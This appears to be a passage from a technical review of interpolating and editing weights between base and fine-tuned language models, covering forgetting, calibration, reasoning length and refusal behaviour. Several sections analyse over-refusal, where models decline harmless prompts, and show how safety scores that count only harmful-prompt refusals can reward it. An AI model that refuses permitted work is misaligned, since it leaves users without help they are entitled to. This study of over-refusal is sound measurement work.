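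The absent tokens' embeddings had mostly drifted in one common direction. Removing that drift after training recovered only 0.7% to 4.6% of the forgetting, even at the best strength, which is the most important result for a test that edits finished checkpoints. Removing the drift completely made the model worse at Korean. Han and colleagues think the embeddings had also acquired smaller changes that compensated for the drift. When they kept the drift and deleted those smaller changes, forgetting grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4. Someone who only reversed the drift would have concluded that these weights hardly mattered.

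### Whether the locations conflict

These results name scattered weights, bottom layers, value and output weights, and output embeddings. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the training data. Han and colleagues checked this by tuning on Alpaca, a set of English instructions, and KoAlpaca, a Korean counterpart. For Pythia-410M, the one model that used the same learning rate for both, the table gives the forgetting removed, with the change in new learning in brackets:

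| Intervention during training | Alpaca | KoAlpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze attention | 16.0% (−1.0%) | 42.7% (−0.7%) |
| Freeze feed-forward blocks | 27.9% (−5.8%) | 8.2% (−23.1%) |
| Freeze all output embeddings | 2.7% (−1.2%) | −3.7% (+3.0%) |
| Raise ε for output embeddings | 14.6% (−0.1%) | 29.8% (+6.2%) |

Freezing the feed-forward blocks helped most with English instructions, which use familiar vocabulary. With Korean instructions, slowing updates to the inactive output embeddings became much more useful, but so did freezing attention, and Han and colleagues leave open whether attention contributes separately to the forgetting. Freezing all the output embeddings didn't help even with Korean instructions, and they suggest this is because it also blocked the compensating changes.

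OLMo 2 1B is the best case for comparison because it appears in both October 2026 papers. Palit and colleagues recovered most of the old facts while leaving the output embeddings at their tuned values, so those embeddings can't have been the main obstacle in their runs. But they used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and had trained on about 13 million tokens by step 400. Han and colleagues used a rate ten times higher and 60 million tokens for the run whose drift they tried to reverse. Nearly full-size steps on every absent token would do far more damage in that run. The two findings are therefore compatible. The associative memory also shows a mild version of the second, since freezing its output matrix during fine-tuning raised the recovered recall from 56% to 61%.

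The role of the bottom layers is less clear. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* proposes freezing them to reduce forgetting, but when Han and colleagues froze the bottom six blocks of a small Qwen model during Korean training, forgetting got 2.5% worse and the model learned 11% less. Both results can hold, because the first paper studied a switch between question-answering tasks and the second a switch of language. Llama's collapse after its first four layers were restored is not evidence against freezing either. When those layers are frozen from the start, the later layers adapt to them during training. Restoring them afterwards gives the later layers different inputs from the ones they adapted to.

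One pattern in the Llama results doesn't fit an explanation based on the shared shift. All the training questions had places as answers, so a shift towards place names should do most harm to facts with other kinds of answer, such as founders and spouses, which made up most of the second test set of Ye and colleagues. But in the models used for restoration, going from 240 to 1,920 never-known facts lowered scores by 10.4 points on questions about places and only 3.0 points on the other topics. This looks more like what happened to set B, whose answers came from the same half as the new ones, and where interference between individual facts eroded recall. Removing the shared shift barely helped such facts.

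This can be tested on the same Llama checkpoints. If a shared shift hides the lost facts, deleting the top direction of each weight update should recover more of them than either restoring a random fifth of the weights or using a uniform α of 0.8. If the three edits do equally well, the gain from restoring the most-changed weights probably came from shrinking the update, and is only weak evidence of where the facts went.

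## Refusals and confidence

A recall question has one right answer, so a single accuracy score can show both a loss and its recovery. Refusing, however, is right for some prompts and wrong for others. If an edited model refuses fewer harmless requests, it may have become better at distinguishing them from harmful ones, or it may just refuse less of everything. The refusal rate on harmless requests can be the same in both cases.

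### Threshold and discrimination

Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, it describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Applied to refusals, each prompt produces some amount of evidence of harm inside the model, and the model refuses if that amount is above its threshold. Harmful prompts produce more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap, so no threshold sorts them perfectly. Two numbers summarise the model's behaviour:

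d′ = z(harmful refusal rate) − z(harmless refusal rate)

c = −½ [ z(harmful refusal rate) + z(harmless refusal rate) ]

The function z converts a percentage to a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 98% about 2.05. The separation d′ is the distance between the average evidence for harmful prompts and the average for harmless ones, and moving the threshold doesn't change it. The criterion c, which *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls the refusal threshold, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A lower c means more refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

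Suppose safety training leaves a model refusing 98% of harmful prompts and 30% of harmless ones, and an experimenter then interpolates towards the base. Here are two possible outcomes, with invented numbers:

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 98% | 30% | 2.58 | −0.76 |
| Interpolated, outcome A | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| Interpolated, outcome B | 97% | 10% | 3.16 | −0.30 |

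In outcome A, only the refusal threshold moved. The model refuses a third as many harmless prompts as before but answers five times as many harmful ones. In outcome B, the model is better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. If the base model refused 5% of harmless prompts, recovery on that rate is 80% in both outcomes, so you can't distinguish them by recovery alone.

Thresholds seem easy to move. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that changing a model's system prompt affects the threshold, c, more than discriminability, d′. If a weight edit shifts only c, a sentence in the prompt might therefore have had the same effect, so the edit is weak evidence that the weights it changed had damaged the model's judgement.

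The formula for d′ gives infinity when a rate is 0% or 100%, so the paper uses a standard correction, adding half a refusal to each count and one prompt to each total. The formula also assumes that the evidence is equally spread out for harmful and harmless prompts. If it isn't, moving the threshold alone can change the computed d′. One can check for this by running the fine-tuned model under several stricter and looser system prompts and plotting the resulting pairs of refusal rates. An edited model has better discrimination only if its pair of rates lies above that curve. Because d′ depends on how deceptive the test prompts are, it can be compared only between models tested on the same prompts.

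Even a real rise in d′ after interpolation does not necessarily mean that an old ability has returned, because averaging the weights of two models that make different mistakes can cancel some of those mistakes.

### Training data and discrimination

Lu and colleagues' argument about similar gradients suggests that teaching a model to refuse harmful prompts also makes it refuse harmless ones that look similar. This is mostly a prediction about the model's threshold for refusing. How well the model can still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones after training can depend on the training examples.

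*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares safety examples that contain only a refusal statement with examples that contain only a rationale. After training on 1,024 refusal-only examples, Llama-3.1-8B declined 99% of the harmful prompts in one test set and 76% of the safe prompts in another, a d′ of about 1.6. With 1,024 rationale-only examples, it declined 97% of the harmful prompts and 29% of the safe ones, a d′ of about 2.4. A general reluctance to refuse therefore can't explain most of the improvement on safe prompts. Two deltas from the same base can differ substantially in discrimination, so a poor d′ after one training run doesn't show that safety training necessarily causes one.

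### Filtering the delta

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals that a model already had. Abro and Tahir tested whether their repair method, DG-Hard, restores them. It treats each weight matrix separately and uses no data:

1. Write the change in the matrix as a sum of pieces s·uvᵀ, ordered by their size s.
2. Find the median size.
3. For a square matrix, delete every piece smaller than 2.858 times the median.
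4. Add the remaining pieces back to the base weights.

The cutoff comes from random matrix theory. If an n × n matrix contains only independent noise with standard deviation σ, its largest piece is about 2σ√n in size, so a larger piece probably reflects something systematic. The best cutoff for recovering a simple signal from such noise is slightly higher, at (4/√3)σ√n, or about 2.31σ√n. The median size of the pieces gives an estimate of σ. Because the cutoff is well above the median, the method always deletes more than half of the pieces, though these may account for much less than half of the delta's squared length.

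Across the capability benchmarks, the filter reversed an average of 81% of the damage, compared with 76% for uniform interpolation. It also kept 73% of the incidental improvements from fine-tuning, compared with 56%. But the filter's advantage came mainly from the Qwen model. Interpolation had a higher combined score than the filter on four of the seven Llama models and tied on two.

The table gives the published percentages of harmful and safe prompts refused, in that order. The last two columns are calculated from these percentages, with the correction for extreme values. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 200 harmful and 250 safe prompts.

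| Model and tuning task | Base | Tuned | Repaired | d′: base, tuned, repaired | c: base, tuned, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Winogrande | 96.0 / 2.8 | 81.0 / 0.8 | 94.5 / 1.2 | 3.6, 3.2, 3.8 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.3 |
| Qwen, WikiQA | 97.0 / 2.8 | 100.0 / 15.6 | 97.0 / 4.0 | 3.7, 3.8, 3.6 | 0.0, −0.9, −0.1 |
| Qwen, MedQA | 95.0 / 2.0 | 99.5 / 4.4 | 91.5 / 1.2 | 3.6, 4.1, 3.6 | 0.2, −0.4, 0.4 |
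| Llama, Winogrande | 88.0 / 8.0 | 75.5 / 3.6 | 84.0 / 5.6 | 2.6, 2.5, 2.6 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 |
| Llama, WikiQA | 87.5 / 7.6 | 84.5 / 4.4 | 87.5 / 6.8 | 2.6, 2.7, 2.6 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Llama, MedQA | 87.5 / 7.6 | 79.0 / 4.0 | 84.0 / 5.2 | 2.6, 2.5, 2.6 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 |

On Llama, fine-tuning hardly changed d′, which measures how well the model tells harmful prompts from safe ones. Fine-tuning did raise the threshold for refusal, so the model refused fewer prompts of both kinds, and the filter moved the threshold part of the way back. The two refusal rates together suggest that the Winogrande model kept its ability to tell the prompts apart, although the rate on harmful prompts alone makes it look as if the model lost 12.5 points of safety and regained 8.5.

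The Qwen d′ values vary more, but they are also noisier, with standard errors of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. When a model refuses only two or three of 250 safe prompts, one prompt more or less changes d′ noticeably. For the WikiQA model, the change is again mostly a shift in the refusal threshold. Tuning on MedQA made the model stricter, but the repair overcorrected, and the repaired model refused fewer harmful prompts than the base model did.

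Abro and Tahir conclude that the refusal changes come from the same noise-like residue as the damage to other capabilities. The repair moved the refusal threshold back both where tuning had raised it and where tuning had lowered it, which is consistent with their conclusion. But moving most of the weights partway towards the base model could have the same effect, and their refusal results include no interpolated model for comparison.

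The DG-Hard results also appear to conflict with the recall experiments. Palit and colleagues brought back old facts by deleting the largest piece of each weight change, while DG-Hard keeps the largest pieces and deletes the small ones. The findings can both be right if one strong shared shift hides facts and many weak changes disturb refusals. Both edits may also work partly by shrinking the delta. Applying each edit to the same checkpoint and measuring recall and refusals would help distinguish these explanations.

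### Merging a refuser with a harm classifier

A model can recognise harm in more than one way, and merging can preserve one while losing another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a Gemma chat model with a billion parameters. One learned to sort medical prompts from the CARES dataset into four levels of harmfulness. The other learned to refuse jailbreaks, which are disguised harmful requests, while answering harmless ones. The researchers then merged the copies in four ways, weighting them equally. Linear averaging and spherical interpolation gave almost the same model, as expected for checkpoints this close together. The other two methods were TIES, which drops small fine-tuning changes and resolves disagreements about sign, and DARE-TIES, which first deletes changes at random and scales up the rest.

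| Model | Harm-level accuracy | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3% | 28.7% | 7.1% | 0.91 |
| Tuned to classify | 77.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | – |
| Tuned to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 26.2% | 1.81 |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 19.0% | 1.76 |
| Spherical merge | 12.9% | 81.2% | 19.5% | 1.74 |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 25.7% | 1.58 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 27.1% | 1.66 |

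All four merges still refused 81% to 85% of jailbreaks, but their classification accuracy fell to 12.9% or lower. Choudhary and colleagues describe this as refusal overwriting recognition. The last column, calculated from their two refusal rates, complicates that description. The linear merge kept 94% of the gain in d′ from refusal training, and it refused fewer harmless prompts mainly because its threshold for refusing had risen. So it could still separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts nearly as well as the refuser, although it could no longer grade medical prompts.

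The classification score also seems to depend on whether a model answers with a harm level, not only on whether it recognizes harm. Random guessing among the four levels would score about 25%, but the base model scored 0.3%, probably because it didn't answer with a level. Scores of 13% or less in the merged models may likewise mean that they often refused or answered in another form. Scoring the probabilities that the merged models assign to the four labels would show whether they could still grade harm.

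The two task vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, so they did not simply cancel out. But the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the other in every layer. The refuser was trained on about 262,000 examples and the classifier on about 9,000. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the collapse to this difference in size. The mechanism is clear for TIES, which gives more weight to large changes. Where the two vectors had opposite signs, TIES used the refusal vector's sign 73.5% of the time.

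The explanation works less well for the linear merge, which keeps exactly half of each vector regardless of length. The classifier might have failed at half strength even without the refusal vector. Testing θ_0 + 0.5τ, with τ as the classifier's delta alone, would show whether it does, but the experiments didn't include that model.

After the refuser was retrained on 9,000 examples to match the classifier, accuracy still fell to 10.5% under linear and spherical merging and to 0.4% under TIES, so the amount of data is not the whole explanation. The DARE-TIES merge now classified 20.0% of the prompts correctly, but it refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks and 7.6% of harmless prompts. Those refusal rates are close to the base model's, so this merge regained some classification ability but lost nearly all that refusal training had added.

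Their analysis of attention heads shows that a component can remain important to a merged model without doing its original job, which is a caution for anyone restoring single components. They searched for the heads that each model needed for its task. After merging, 49% to 65% of the heads that the classifier had needed were still necessary, yet accuracy was 12.9% at best.

### Refusals in merges of many models

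Merging studies often measure safety only by the refusal rate on harmful prompts, which rewards a low threshold for refusing. *SLIM* (Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo, 2026) illustrates the problem well because it also measures the refusal rate on harmless prompts. Its method merges eight models fine-tuned from one base for different purposes, including safety. It tests each model and each equal mixture of two, 36 in all, fits a quadratic curve to the scores and picks the mixture with the best predicted average.

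They then ran the finished merges on 749 harmful and 940 harmless prompts, including harmless ones written to resemble attacks. These are four of their results:

| Merge | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Balanced score | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SLIM | 75.6% | 16.3% | 79.6 | 1.68 |
| Llama, evolutionary search | 52.6% | 3.3% | 74.6 | 1.90 |
| Gemma, SLIM | 58.6% | 5.6% | 76.5 | 1.81 |
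| Gemma, fit to random mixtures | 66.6% | 19.3% | 73.6 | 1.30 |

The rows for other methods average three runs, so their d′ values are approximate. On harmful prompts alone, SLIM's Llama merge looks 23 points safer than the merge from evolutionary search, which tries 200 mixtures and keeps the best. But SLIM's merge also refuses five times as many harmless prompts, and its d′ is lower. The Gemma results show more clearly how a safety score can reward over-refusal. There, the merge from the fit to random mixtures refuses more harmful prompts than SLIM's but is much worse at distinguishing them from harmless ones. Its refusal rate on harmless prompts also varied widely between runs.

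Jeong and colleagues use a balanced score, the average of the harmful refusal rate and the harmless answer rate. SLIM's Llama merge has a higher balanced score than the evolutionary one but a lower d′. The balanced score depends on the threshold as well as on discrimination, and SLIM's threshold is already close to the midpoint. If the normal model holds, moving both merges' thresholds to the midpoint would raise the evolutionary merge's balanced score to about 83 and SLIM's to only about 80. The balanced score is therefore better for judging how a merge behaves as released, and d′ for judging what it could do with a different threshold.

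Refusals of harmless requests were measured only for the finished merges, not for the base models or the eight models that were merged. The results show how much a safety score can mislead when it counts only refusals of harmful requests, but not whether merging restored any ability lost in fine-tuning to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### The line from base to tuned model

Interpolation can bring back refusals. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on three families of chat models tuned on reasoning, medical dialogue, code and tool use. In every setting, the tuned models gave more harmful answers to harmful prompts than the originals. Interpolating back towards the original chat model often reduced these answers to near the original level, while performance on the new task held steady or improved.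 Dropout and weight decay, two common regularization methods, helped only a little.

But they scored only harmful prompts, so the recovered refusals could reflect better discrimination between harmful and harmless prompts or, as in the Llama models above, a threshold returning to its earlier level. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) plots refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, but at successive training checkpoints, which need not lie on the straight line in weight space between the first and the last.

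Abro and Tahir, Choudhary and colleagues, and Jeong and colleagues measured both rates, but only for finished repairs or merges. None of them traced d′ along the line from the base to the tuned model. This would take little extra work for anyone who already scores harmful prompts at each α, because they would only have to add a set of harmless ones. Until someone does this, we have evidence from refusals that editing weights can move the threshold, but little evidence about whether interpolation restores discrimination.

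### Different tasks may need different corrections

A single α may also be too coarse an adjustment for refusals. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied a Llama chat model that refused harmless tasks, such as translating an alarming sentence or judging its sentiment. They compared the model's internal states on tasks it refused and answered. For harmful requests, the difference was similar across tasks, and a single direction captured about 80% of it. For mistaken refusals, the difference varied by task and spread over more dimensions. It overlapped only partly with the direction for harmful requests, with a cosine of 0.41 in one of the middle layers.

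This evidence concerns activations, so it doesn't show that separate weight changes cause the mistaken refusals on each task. The main comparison also uses only 48 mistaken refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis, though an appendix covers twelve tasks. But if safety training raised refusals by different amounts on different tasks, the α that repairs one task could be too weak for another and unnecessary for a third.

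Pooling tasks can also distort d′. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful and 10% of harmless prompts on one task, and 99% and 39% on another. Its d′ is about 2.6 on each. With equal numbers of prompts from both tasks, the pooled rates are 94.5% and 24.5%, which give a d′ of only about 2.3. An edit that matched the second task's threshold to the first's would raise the pooled d′ without improving discrimination on either task. Researchers who interpolate should report both refusal rates for each task as well as overall.

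### Confidence after instruction tuning

Confidence raises a similar problem, because a model can become too sure of its answers without becoming worse at choosing them. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, traced this loss along the whole line between pre-trained models and their instruction-tuned versions. They measured it with the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

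calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. If a model is 90% confident in every answer and gets 40% right, its calibration error is 0.5.

On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test with ten options per question, instruction tuning raised the calibration error of Gemma-3-12B from 0.02 to 0.53. Calibration error rose sharply in all seven Gemma and Qwen models compared on this test, while accuracy rose in three and fell in four. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the average confidence of the larger Gemma models rose from around 40% to over 90%.

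These are the results for linear interpolation between the two versions of Gemma-3-12B. The gain columns show how much of the improvement from instruction tuning each model kept on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, and on hard competition maths:

| α | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration recovery | IFEval gain kept | Maths gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
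| 0 | 42.4% | 0.024 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 44.1% | 0.173 | 71% | 27% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 44.0% | 0.266 | 52% | 47% | 68% |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.353 | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.431 | 20% | 96% | 100% |
| 1 | 39.8% | 0.533 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Up to α = 0.7, the intermediate models answered more MMLU-Pro questions correctly than either parent. The best Gemma merges with 12 and 27 billion weights beat their instruction-tuned parents by more than four points and their pre-trained parents, which were the better ones, by about two. Spherical interpolation gave nearly the same scores as linear.

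Interpolation does less well on instruction following. At α = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, calibration recovery and the IFEval gain add up to between 97% and 99%, about what choosing at random between the two original checkpoints would give. So the claim that interpolation beats the trade-off holds for MMLU-Pro accuracy and maths, but at these values of α it doesn't hold for instruction following, arguably the purpose of instruction tuning.

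The total is better at α = 0.9, but part of the improvement may be an artefact. Calibration error rises by about 0.04 for each 0.1 increase in α between 0.5 and 0.9, then by 0.10 between 0.9 and 1, and by only 0.015 between 1 and 1.1. Llama-3.1-8B shows a larger jump, from 0.064 at α = 0.9 to 0.191 at α = 1, and its IFEval score nearly doubles over the same step. The loss could be concentrated near α = 1, but a difference in evaluation setup between the released and merged models, such as the prompt format, would produce the same pattern. Testing α = 0.95 and retesting the α = 1 model after re-saving it through the merging software would distinguish the two explanations.

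Raising α above 1 made everything worse. At α = 2, Gemma's MMLU-Pro accuracy was 11.6%, close to chance for ten options, and its calibration error was 0.67. Overconfidence therefore keeps growing as more of the delta is applied.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the recovery occurs because instruction tuning moves a model into a narrow, overconfident minimum of the loss and interpolation moves it back towards a broader one. They didn't measure the shape of the loss. The gain in accuracy may come from pooling, as in Wortsman and colleagues' image classifiers.

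The merged models were also tested on SimBench to see whether their answers had become more varied. SimBench asks a model to predict how a group's answers to survey questions and similar tasks will be distributed. The best merged model scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the pre-trained parent and 18.2 for the instruction-tuned one. This is better evidence of a useful change than the calibration error alone, because the task requires realistic probabilities and not just lower ones.

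### Temperature scaling as a comparison

The standard fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's answer scores with one number T, as in Yang's correction. This keeps the answers in the same order, so the model picks the same answer and its accuracy can't rise. As Hu and colleagues point out, fitting T also requires labelled examples for each task, while merging does not.

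Temperature scaling is a useful control even for someone who prefers to merge. Much like a refusal threshold, a temperature can correct a general bias without improving the underlying judgement. If a single temperature fitted on separate questions restored calibration as well as interpolation did, the recovered calibration would not be evidence that interpolation had undone anything more specific than general overconfidence. The extra accuracy would still need another explanation. Hu and colleagues compare the methods by argument and report no calibration errors for temperature-scaled models.

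Calibration error also doesn't measure the counterpart of d′, which is how often a correct answer gets higher confidence than an incorrect one. A model that gives every answer 42% confidence and is right 42% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Interpolation might improve this separation, or it might leave it unchanged while lowering confidence across the board, and accuracy and calibration error together aren't enough to tell which.

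### The safety cost of restoring confidence

Moving towards a pre-trained model can also undo safety training, so Hu and colleagues ran two safety tests along the interpolation line for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. A higher score is safer on ToxiGen, which they describe as a measure of toxicity, and a lower score is safer on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

| α | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
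|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

With nine tenths of the delta, Gemma kept only about a third of its gain on ToxiGen, and Qwen kept none. This is another large jump in the last tenth of the line, so the doubt about testing conditions applies here too. Gemma's score stays within 0.1 points of 43.2 from α = 0 to α = 0.5, which looks like the model is giving the same answer to every question. Neither test compares refusals of harmful and harmless requests, so the sweep can't provide a d′.

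They write that no merged model is less safe than the pre-trained one, and argue that this must be true because the pre-trained weights are already public. Their results don't quite support this. All nine Qwen merges scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the pre-trained model on ToxiGen. All nine Gemma merges, and most of the Qwen ones, answered more of the hazardous-knowledge questions correctly than the pre-trained model did. The differences are small, and the second may have the same cause as the better MMLU-Pro scores, because a merged model that is more accurate on multiple-choice questions in general will probably be more accurate on hazardous-knowledge questions too.

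## Response length

Training a model to reason at length can stop it from giving short answers. Alibaba publishes Qwen3-4B in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Thinking version, which writes out its reasoning first. In *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K. The Thinking model solved 95.5% with an average of 1,510 tokens, and the Instruct model solved 94.3% with 349. Interpolating their weights, with 30% Thinking and 70% Instruct, produced a model that solved 94.0% with 383 tokens. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an earlier case, Kimi k1.5, whose developers averaged the weights of a long-reasoning and a short-reasoning model and lost little accuracy.

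### Mixing siblings

Neither Qwen model is the other's base. They are siblings, so the mixture is

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_I + λθ_T = θ_0 + (1 − λ)τ_I + λτ_T

where I stands for Instruct, T for Thinking, and λ is the Thinking model's share. Lowering λ removes part of the reasoning delta and also adds part of the Instruct delta. Shorter answers could come from either change, and the added Instruct delta brings in a habit from another training run, so it reverses nothing. Recovery measured against a sibling also has a different meaning. At 100%, the mixture is as brief as Instruct, which need not be as brief as the model was before its reasoning training.

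In *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a comparison that helps separate the two explanations. They mixed the Thinking model with either Instruct or the pre-trained Qwen3-4B, apparently at λ = 0.8 both times. AIME 2025 is a set of 30 competition maths problems.

| Model | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens | GPQA accuracy | GPQA tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
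| Thinking alone | 80.4% | 22,813 | 65.8% | 9,114 |
| One fifth Instruct | 80.5% | 17,574 | 66.2% | 8,427 |
| One fifth pre-trained | 67.7% | 18,867 | 62.3% | 6,790 |

Mixing in the pre-trained model shortened responses by 17% on AIME and by a quarter on GPQA, even though that model has had no chat training in brief answers. Weakening the reasoning delta therefore seems to shorten answers by itself. The main benefit of using the Instruct model was that it preserved accuracy.

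The pre-trained model is probably not the right base either. By Wu and colleagues' measure of weight difference, Instruct and Thinking are 0.027 apart, while they are 0.056 and 0.064 from the pre-trained model. Two unrelated changes of that size would leave them further from each other than from the pre-trained model, so they probably share much of their later training and split at a checkpoint that Alibaba hasn't published. Mixing in the pre-trained model also undoes some of that shared training, which may be why accuracy fell.

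### Three stages

Wu and colleagues followed the whole line from Instruct to Thinking. They sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem and 8 to each question in GPQA and IFEval, the test of checkable instructions. They counted an answer as explicit thinking if it contained the marker that closes the reasoning passage. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| λ | Explicit thinking | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens | GPQA accuracy | GPQA tokens | IFEval accuracy | IFEval tokens |
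|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 46.6% | 15,097 | 41.3% | 570 | 83.5% | 1,174 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 52.2% | 16,794 | 48.9% | 1,107 | 79.7% | 4,933 |
| 0.4 | 1–4% | 55.8% | 12,448 | 61.3% | 5,634 | 70.2% | 6,492 |
| 0.5 | 60–70% | 62.5% | 11,189 | 64.5% | 7,548 | 68.8% | 2,932 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 71.0% | 12,681 | 66.2% | 8,769 | 85.9% | 1,445 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 80.5% | 17,574 | 66.2% | 8,427 | 86.9% | 1,556 |
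| 1 | 100% | 80.4% | 22,813 | 65.8% | 9,114 | 86.6% | 2,091 |

Explicit thinking stays near zero up to about λ = 0.4. Over this range, GPQA answers grow tenfold in length and accuracy rises by 20 points. AIME accuracy also rises, but the answers lengthen only at first and are shorter than Instruct's by the time λ reaches 0.4.

As the interpolation weight increases from 0.4 to 0.6, the closing marker goes from rare to almost universal. AIME accuracy rises by 15 points, but the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 64 attempts stays at 90%, so the model has become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

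AIME answers nearly double in length as the interpolation coefficient rises from 0.6 to 1. AIME accuracy keeps rising until about 0.8 and then levels off, while answers grow by another 5,000 tokens between 0.8 and 1. On the other two tests, accuracy hardly changes after 0.6.

The larger Qwen3-30B and a Llama-3.1-8B pair pass through the same stages. The marker appears between 0.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3-30B and between 0.4 and 0.8 for Llama. Llama has no official thinking version, so Wu and colleagues used one that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1.

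On IFEval, accuracy at λ = 0.4 is 13 points below Instruct's, and the answers are three times as long as the Thinking model's. Wu and colleagues point out that some prompts limit the length of the answer. One of their examples suggests another reason for the low accuracy. Asked to choose one of three phrases, the 0.4 model deliberated as the Thinking model did, but ended the deliberation with a marker meant for tool calls. Such an answer is not counted as explicit thinking, and a grader that discards everything before the usual marker would treat the deliberation as part of the reply. The "near zero" count in the first stage is therefore partly due to deliberation that ended with the wrong marker. Some answers may also have continued until they were cut off. If about 8% ran to the 64,000-token limit and the rest were of ordinary length, the average would be about 6,500 tokens.

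### A threshold or separate abilities

A gradual change inside the model could explain the sudden appearance of the thinking marker. On IFEval, the marker's frequency is 1.6%, 69.9% and 99.6% at λ = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The corresponding log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are −4.1, 0.8 and 5.5, which are almost equally spaced. A score that rises linearly with λ would produce this jump when converted to a probability. Yang, Si and colleagues also found a smooth change inside the same pair of models. They took the internal state at the thinking marker for 50 maths problems, and its position along the main direction of variation had a correlation of 0.974 with λ.

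The results for the 30B pair are better evidence that the marker and accuracy do not always go together. At λ = 0.5, the model closed a thinking passage in only 1.5% of its GPQA answers but scored 69.8%, against 69.1% for the Thinking model. Its answers were still nearly as long as the Thinking model's, at 6,402 tokens against 7,291. The Instruct model scored 55.7% with 1,813 tokens. Length and accuracy therefore rose together on GPQA, whereas at the far end of the AIME line length increased without a gain in accuracy.

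Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Thinking Spectrum*, tested the same Qwen pairs from λ = 0.60 to 0.70 in steps of 0.01, with 20 repeats. For the 30B pair, most of the gain on AIME 2024 came between 0.60 and 0.63. On AIME 2025, which was harder for these models, most of the gain came between 0.61 and 0.65, and on the still harder HMMT 2025 the gain only began around 0.69. They compare this with abilities that emerge during training, and suggest that mixing approximates the checkpoints between a direct model and a thinking one. They acknowledge that those checkpoints never existed, because the developers didn't train the models that way.

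Simple arithmetic could also explain the order. If a solution needs n correct steps and each succeeds with probability p, the whole solution is correct with probability pⁿ. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 raises this probability from 60% to 90% for 10 steps, and from 8% to 61% for 50. A steady improvement in each step would therefore show up later on problems with longer solutions.

These curves come from uniform interpolation, which can't show whether length, marker and accuracy depend on different weights. Testing this requires editing only parts of the network.

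### Layers and modules

Wu and colleagues applied the λ = 0.8 mixture to some of the 36 layers and left the others at their Instruct values. The results are for AIME 2025:

| Layers mixed | Accuracy | Tokens | Explicit thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Instruct) | 46.6% | 15,097 | 0% |
| First third | 42.5% | 32,151 | 0% |
| Middle third | 54.7% | 20,679 | 11% |
| Last third | 51.4% | 14,987 | 31% |
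| First two thirds | 59.1% | 18,044 | 48% |
| Last two thirds | 69.5% | 13,159 | 100% |
| All | 80.5% | 17,574 | 100% |

Grafting only the last two thirds of the layers is enough to make the model think explicitly every time. Accuracy still falls by 11 points without the first third, so those layers help the model answer correctly even though they aren't needed to produce the thinking marker. Grafting only the first third doubled the length of the answers and made them slightly worse, which looks more like damage from mixing the layers than like reasoning.

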